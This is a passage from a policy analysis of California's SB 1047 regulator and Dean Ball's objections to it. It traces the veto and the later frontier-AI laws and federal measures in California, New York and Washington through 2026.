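On the podcast, Ball was more relaxed about guidance in general. He called it "soft law" and said it had the benefit of flexibility, but had not decided whether it was good or bad. He worried that it could be arbitrary. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who by his account had said she liked open-source AI but would look down on companies that started out open and later closed their models. He thought a company might therefore feel pressure to release a model openly even if it had come to believe that doing so was dangerous.

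The Khan example illustrates well how an official can influence companies without making a rule. But Khan's agency, unlike the Government Operations Agency, could bring cases itself. The Government Operations Agency would have had to persuade the Board to approve its guidance and then rely on the Attorney General to act on it.

Publishing the safety protocols might also have made the state's guidance less important, because a developer could have pointed to what its competitors did. After the veto, Ball told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry and would have helped clarify what reasonable care meant.

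### Binding rules for auditors

The August amendments increased the Agency's power over audits. Developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026, two years earlier than under the July text. Starting in 2027, auditors would have to follow the Agency's rules for those audits, whereas the Division could only have offered them guidance. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly could be fined.

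Calvin said the rules would be fairly narrow and would cover how to conduct a good and fair audit, not how to build a model. Their purpose was to keep auditors from competing by being lenient. The enrolled text largely supports his description, since the regulations had to serve the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process".

Ball thought the Agency could abuse this power. It might decide, for instance, that an effective audit has to examine how people use a model. A company that releases its model for anyone to download cannot see how people use it, so it could never pass such an audit. The state would then have made open models unlawful without explicitly banning them. Ball admitted that he had not worked this out in detail.

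His example probably goes too far, because the bill did not require a clean audit before a model could be released. The developer had to retain an auditor and publish a redacted version of the report, which would list any failures to comply. An open developer might well have received an embarrassing report every year, and the Attorney General could have used it in court. Still, this was the only part of the final bill that let the Agency write binding rules about anything other than the thresholds, and "effectiveness" is vague enough to be read broadly.

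### The June argument after the amendments

In his June essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball had imagined a new agency with little to do, eager to prove its worth and worried about its budget. The amendments weakened this part of his argument most. The final bill created no dedicated division, and the Government Operations Agency already runs much of the state's internal administration, so it does not need an AI scandal to justify its existence. Ball himself described it as a provider of back-office services such as personnel and IT, though he meant this as a criticism, since he did not think such an agency had the culture or skills to regulate frontier technology.

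Some specialists would have remained. The Governor could appoint an executive officer to run the Board, and Agency staff would have had to produce thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year. They would have had more regular work than the idle officials Ball described, and a much smaller organisation to defend. They would also have been less dependent on AI companies, because their salaries would not have come from fees and Board members could not have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

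The $10 million floor, which the Agency could not change, also removed most of Ball's worry about fine-tuned models. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that many people fine-tune a model for $5 or $100. He supported the bill but thought the floor was too high and let application developers off too easily.

Mowshowitz argued that the dollar floors would effectively let the Agency only raise the computing thresholds. The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and the cost floor. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, every newly trained model above the cost floor would also exceed the computing threshold, so lowering that threshold would cover no additional models. He was very confident that prices would fall that far by 2027.

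At a price of one dollar for 10^18 operations, the training threshold of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, but the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. The price would have had to fall to about 33 cents for that much fine-tuning to cost $10 million, the bill's minimum. Until then, the Agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold and covered a few more companies, but only those that had spent more than $10 million adapting a single model, which would have excluded an ordinary school-software company.

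The final bill required Board members to be free of outside influence and not to "seek or take instructions from another", but it also let whoever had appointed them dismiss them at any time. A Governor under political pressure from a teachers' union could have replaced five of the nine members, although the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements. The amendments did not affect Ball's assumptions that AI will threaten powerful groups and that the same general models will be used in many industries, because those assumptions do not depend on the bill.

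Developers would now send their safety paperwork to the Attorney General, whose office Ball had preferred in June to a specialised regulator. Each year they would have to explain how their safety protocols might prove insufficient. Ball complained that for open models this amounted to a compulsory letter admitting that they were less secure, and that the letter "can and will be used against them". The requirement was somewhat milder than in the July text, which had demanded the same assessment under penalty of perjury.

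The change of recipient did not reassure Ball. On the podcast he described an aggressive California prosecutor who wants to make a national name and brings a novel case after a cyberattack, when nobody knows exactly what the AI model contributed. He warned that one judge's bad opinion could then set the standard for the whole country. Calvin replied that negligence law already works this way. Ball answered that courts have made it quite hard to sue software makers for negligence, and that without SB 1047 they might treat AI the same way.

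Ball may be right about software, but his example of an ambitious prosecutor changes his argument. In June he worried about officials who did nothing but regulate AI. The prosecutor has plenty of other work and goes after AI companies anyway, which suggests that giving the job to the Attorney General does less to solve the problem than Ball had thought.

In June he had imagined a lawsuit that was nominally over safety paperwork but really about an AI tutor's history lessons. Under the final text, the state could no longer win a fine in such a case unless there was harm or an imminent threat. But it could more easily seek a court order against the developer, because the July text had allowed those orders only in the same circumstances and the final text dropped that limit. Brookings was therefore wrong to write that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had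 occurred. Calvin explained that California law already reserves such orders for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A complaint about the history lessons would be very unlikely to qualify.

The legislature could still have expanded the Agency's powers later. Mowshowitz called the claim that the Division would inevitably overregulate "moot", though he acknowledged that regulation growing over time is always some worry. Ball also said on the podcast that his political-economy concerns about the Agency were "meaningfully significantly lower" than in his first months of studying the bill. He described a different failure, in which the Agency publishes bland memos full of flowcharts, companies tick the boxes, and everyone becomes complacent until something terrible happens. He did not know which outcome was more likely.

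### What Ball would have accepted

*SB 1047 is Amended* also contains Ball's most important concession. He wrote that something like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms" if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without extensive government-mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible, and if a large company might ignore the risk and publish its model anyway. He did not believe these conditions held, and he did not think predictions by prominent scientists were enough to establish that they would.

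So Ball saw the Agency's surviving powers as a drawback, but one he would have accepted if he had been more worried about AI. He said as much on the podcast, where he called the pace of progress "the fundamental question" for him. He had other reasons to oppose the bill, mainly because he thought a state should not be making national policy, but he suggested that a simplified federal version could be enough for the next few years.

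Calvin replied that waiting was also risky. If AI models suddenly showed frightening abilities, he expected a small number of national security officials to hurriedly write something like the Patriot Act, without the year of public argument that had improved SB 1047. A reader had made a similar point in June, and Ball had answered that there were cheaper ways to prepare. This time Ball agreed that such a rushed response was a major risk of his approach, and called it "the major trade off".

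## September 2024 to December 2026: the veto and the laws that followed

### The veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the Board of Frontier Models only when summarising the bill, and does not give it as a reason for the veto. Newsom's main objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

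None of these objections concerns a regulator's power. One is even an argument for having a regulator, because somebody has to update a framework that, in Newsom's words, "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Under the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds. Newsom also left open the possibility of a California-only law if Congress did not act.

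The day after the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it was wise because the bill had tried to do too much. He listed a regulator for the new auditing industry among the bill's major provisions but thought the public had really debated only liability, which suggests that his own warnings about the agency had drawn little public debate.

Ball now worried that California would turn to use-based regulation. He had long preferred laws about conduct to laws about models, but he did not want businesses to have to file an assessment every time they found a new use for AI. He argued that limiting such rules to "high stakes" uses would not help much, because policymakers stretch such terms to cover nearly everything valuable. Official definitions of "critical infrastructure", for example, include casinos and ballparks. He said that California already required would-be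 state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, under an executive order from Newsom.

Ball also feared that AI safety advocates, having lost with a fairly narrow bill, would join unions and other critics of technology in a much broader campaign. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk. In June he had imagined interest groups bringing about general AI regulation by pressuring an agency, but now he feared they would go straight to the legislature. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller questions instead: whether to require audits, whistleblower protections and some form of transparency.

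California was already regulating AI more widely. Ball noted that, by Newsom's count, he had signed 17 other AI bills from that session (the veto message says "over a dozen"). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, they mainly dealt with deepfakes and digital likenesses. The legislature began this expansion without a frontier-model agency, though an agency might have added to it.

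### California's 2025 law

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits, though a large developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators.

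Three existing offices share the work:

- The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days of their discovery, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. It can make regulations for one purpose only, which is to recognise federal reporting rules as an acceptable substitute for California's.
- The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Only the legislature can adopt them.
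- The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation and reports each year on whistleblower complaints. The act gives the office no power to write rules.

None of the three has a mandate to issue guidance on how to make a model safe. The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of such guidance, has only a separate project on public computing, which depends on funding from the legislature.

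The law also leaves little room for official guidance to become binding in practice, because it contains no general duty of reasonable care for courts to interpret. The state mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own published plan. Outside bodies still have some influence, because the plan must cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. No California office writes those standards.

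In 2025 Ball spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. Soon after leaving, he told Transformer (*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*) that he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. This was a political forecast rather than an endorsement, but SB 53 did contain two of the three pieces into which he had suggested splitting SB 1047, and it had no specialised regulator. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* judged it a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, but warned that its value would depend on how the state carried it out.

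### New York's new office

New York did create a specialised office, inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought most of the law into line with California's but also established the new office.

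The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives this office several powers that the Frontier Model Division would not have had. The table compares the office with the Division proposed in the July 2024 text of SB 1047.

| Feature | Frontier Model Division | New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Five-member Board of Frontier Models | Superintendent of Financial Services |
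| Funding | Fees from developers | Charges on large developers, covering all direct and indirect costs |
| Which models the law covers | Could reset the computing thresholds from 2027 | Can only recommend changes |
| Safety guidance | Required to issue it; developers had to consider it | No specific mandate |
| Binding rules | Mainly on thresholds | Any needed to implement the act, possibly including new reporting duties |
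| Information from developers | Safety protocols, compliance filings and incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and ownership details |
| Audits | Guidance for auditors | No role |
| Penalties it could impose itself | None | $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements |
| Lawsuits over safety duties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Jury instructions | Could propose them | No role |

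The Division would have had more influence than New York's office over what counted as safe, but the office has more direct power over paperwork. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the costs. The statement must list the developer's major owners and "contain all the information required by the office", which gives officials a simple way to ask for more. The act sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing, so this is a registration system rather than a licence.

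The rulemaking power is fairly broad, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and the law firm Wiley, in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes parts of the act as a marked departure from California's law. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote "safety and transparency" if they fit the act's purpose. The act does not define safety, but its main duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The office could probably demand more information about that risk without a new law. It would struggle to justify asking how an AI tutor teaches history, and it has no power to tell the developer what the tutor should teach.

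Some of Ball's 2024 objections apply better to this office than to the final version of SB 1047. The office exists only to carry out this one act, and a small group of very large companies pays for it. Ball had accepted in June 2024 that an office funded in this way would quite likely end up serving the companies. His objection about idle officials is also more plausible here. The staff will have regular filings to read but perhaps few emergencies, because most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

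The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the department, a financial regulator, now has direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside financial services. This authority is far from the department's original field, but the legislature granted it openly, and the department did not acquire it by stretching its existing powers.

### When the first reports are due

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the first official reports on how it has worked are not due until 2027. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by the same date. New York's law takes effect that day, and its new office must report annually from 1 January 2028. As of December 2026, it is therefore too early to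 judge from these reports whether any of the offices will try to widen its scope.

California and New York have given their officials different incentives to recommend broader laws. California's Department of Technology would gain little by recommending that the law cover more companies, because other offices receive the reports and bring the lawsuits. New York's office can recommend changes to the act in its annual report, and it would handle the extra filings itself and recover the extra costs from developers. If it recommended covering smaller companies, that would not prove it was seeking power for its own sake, since the recommendation would be reasonable if their models had become dangerous. A request for authority over schools, hiring or misinformation would be much stronger evidence for Ball's argument.

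### Export controls

In February 2024, Ball said that federal agencies stretch old laws, but didn't name a case. He found a better example of growing regulation in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued new export rules for AI chips. Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* examines those rules in detail.

Ball wrote that "rules beget rules", and the export controls on chips followed that pattern. The controls of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data. Nvidia then sold Chinese firms versions with slower connections but the same computing performance. The government closed that gap in 2023, but Chinese companies could still order chips through third countries or rent computing power abroad. The rule of January 2025 was meant to address this. It divided the world into three tiers of countries and limited what most of them could import. It ran to 168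 pages, on top of more than 200 pages of rules from 2024. A policy meant to keep a limited number of chips from the Chinese military had become a plan for managing the spread of advanced AI worldwide, and Congress had not voted on any of it.

He also expected the rule's cybersecurity standards for American models hosted abroad to become de facto standards for data centres in the United States. This resembles his prediction about California's guidance, except that these standards were binding where they formally applied.

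The example supports only part of the June argument. The rules grew because companies found ways around them, and Ball described the bureau that enforced them as perpetually underfunded, which suggests that its officials were not idle and looking for work. The controls became far broader, but they still governed who could obtain advanced computing power and models. The bureau did not start regulating unrelated uses of AI to please a powerful interest group. Ball was not sure that the government could have avoided this path.

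### Private regulators

In April 2025, Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies, rather than a government regulator, certify developers under government oversight. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive some protection from tort lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, he explained that a state legislature would authorise a public body, either the Attorney General or "a commission of some sort", to license these private bodies.

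Ball's scheme answers one of his complaints about SB 1047, under which a company that followed all the official guidance could still lose in court. But it still leaves officials with discretion. A commission that decides who may certify AI developers could favour certifiers whose standards please the governor or a union. If the protection from lawsuits were valuable enough, most large developers would feel they had to join, so a voluntary standard could become a de facto rule here too, though in Ball's scheme that pressure is deliberate and developers get legal protection in return.

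*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the opposite worry about such schemes, that private certifiers might be lenient because they would compete for the business of the companies they judged. The essay favors compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments.

Ball also moved away from the choice between regulating models and regulating uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House, argued that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on the computing power used to train its models.

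He remained wary of regulation in general. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, he said he feared that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order assigned the National Security Agency to run classified tests to identify "covered frontier models" and set up periods for reviewing models before release. The order called the programme voluntary and disclaimed any power to license models, but the law firm thought it "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Washington think tank CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, saw little appetite for regulation in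 the order.

Later that month, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) reported that the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its new model, Fable 5, days after its release. The government cited national security, while Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He concluded that the voluntary programme was really a compulsory licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

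The OpenAI case is close to what Ball had predicted about guidance, since the company seems to have treated an official request as something it could not refuse. The Anthropic case is different because it involved an outright order rather than advice that gradually became binding. Both cases concerned the release of powerful models on security grounds, so neither is an example of a regulator extending its reach to AI in general.

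They also complicate Ball's earlier case against a permanent agency, because they look much like the rushed national security response that Calvin warned about in August 2024. An agency with published standards might not have prevented them, especially if it were a state agency, but it could have addressed Ball's complaint that nobody knew the requirements.

According to SmarterX's summary of the essay, Ball's own proposal was to regulate laboratories instead of individual models, and to have government-certified independent auditors check each laboratory against its own published safety plan. By then, Ball also had a new professional interest in the question. He had announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was leaving the Foundation for American Innovation to build a frontier policy team at OpenAI.

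As in 2024, Ball distrusted officials with undefined powers and opposed rules for individual models. But he now accepted continuous oversight of frontier developers and a government role in choosing the overseers. Someone in government would have to certify the auditors, as the Division would have done under the first draft of SB 1047. The Division would also have written the standards, whereas Ball's auditors would use the laboratory's own plan. Ball's approach leaves officials less room to add requirements, but it also lets a company make its audit easier by promising less.

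By July the federal government was considering a regulator too. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as an independent body that would vet AI models with input from industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. Lawfare reported that Google had published a version of the idea in June, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an industry-funded standards body of this kind to be running before the end of the year. A single body would have less reason to be lenient than Ball's private certifiers, because it would not have to compete for customers. But the companies it oversaw would still pay for it, as they would have paid for the Division.
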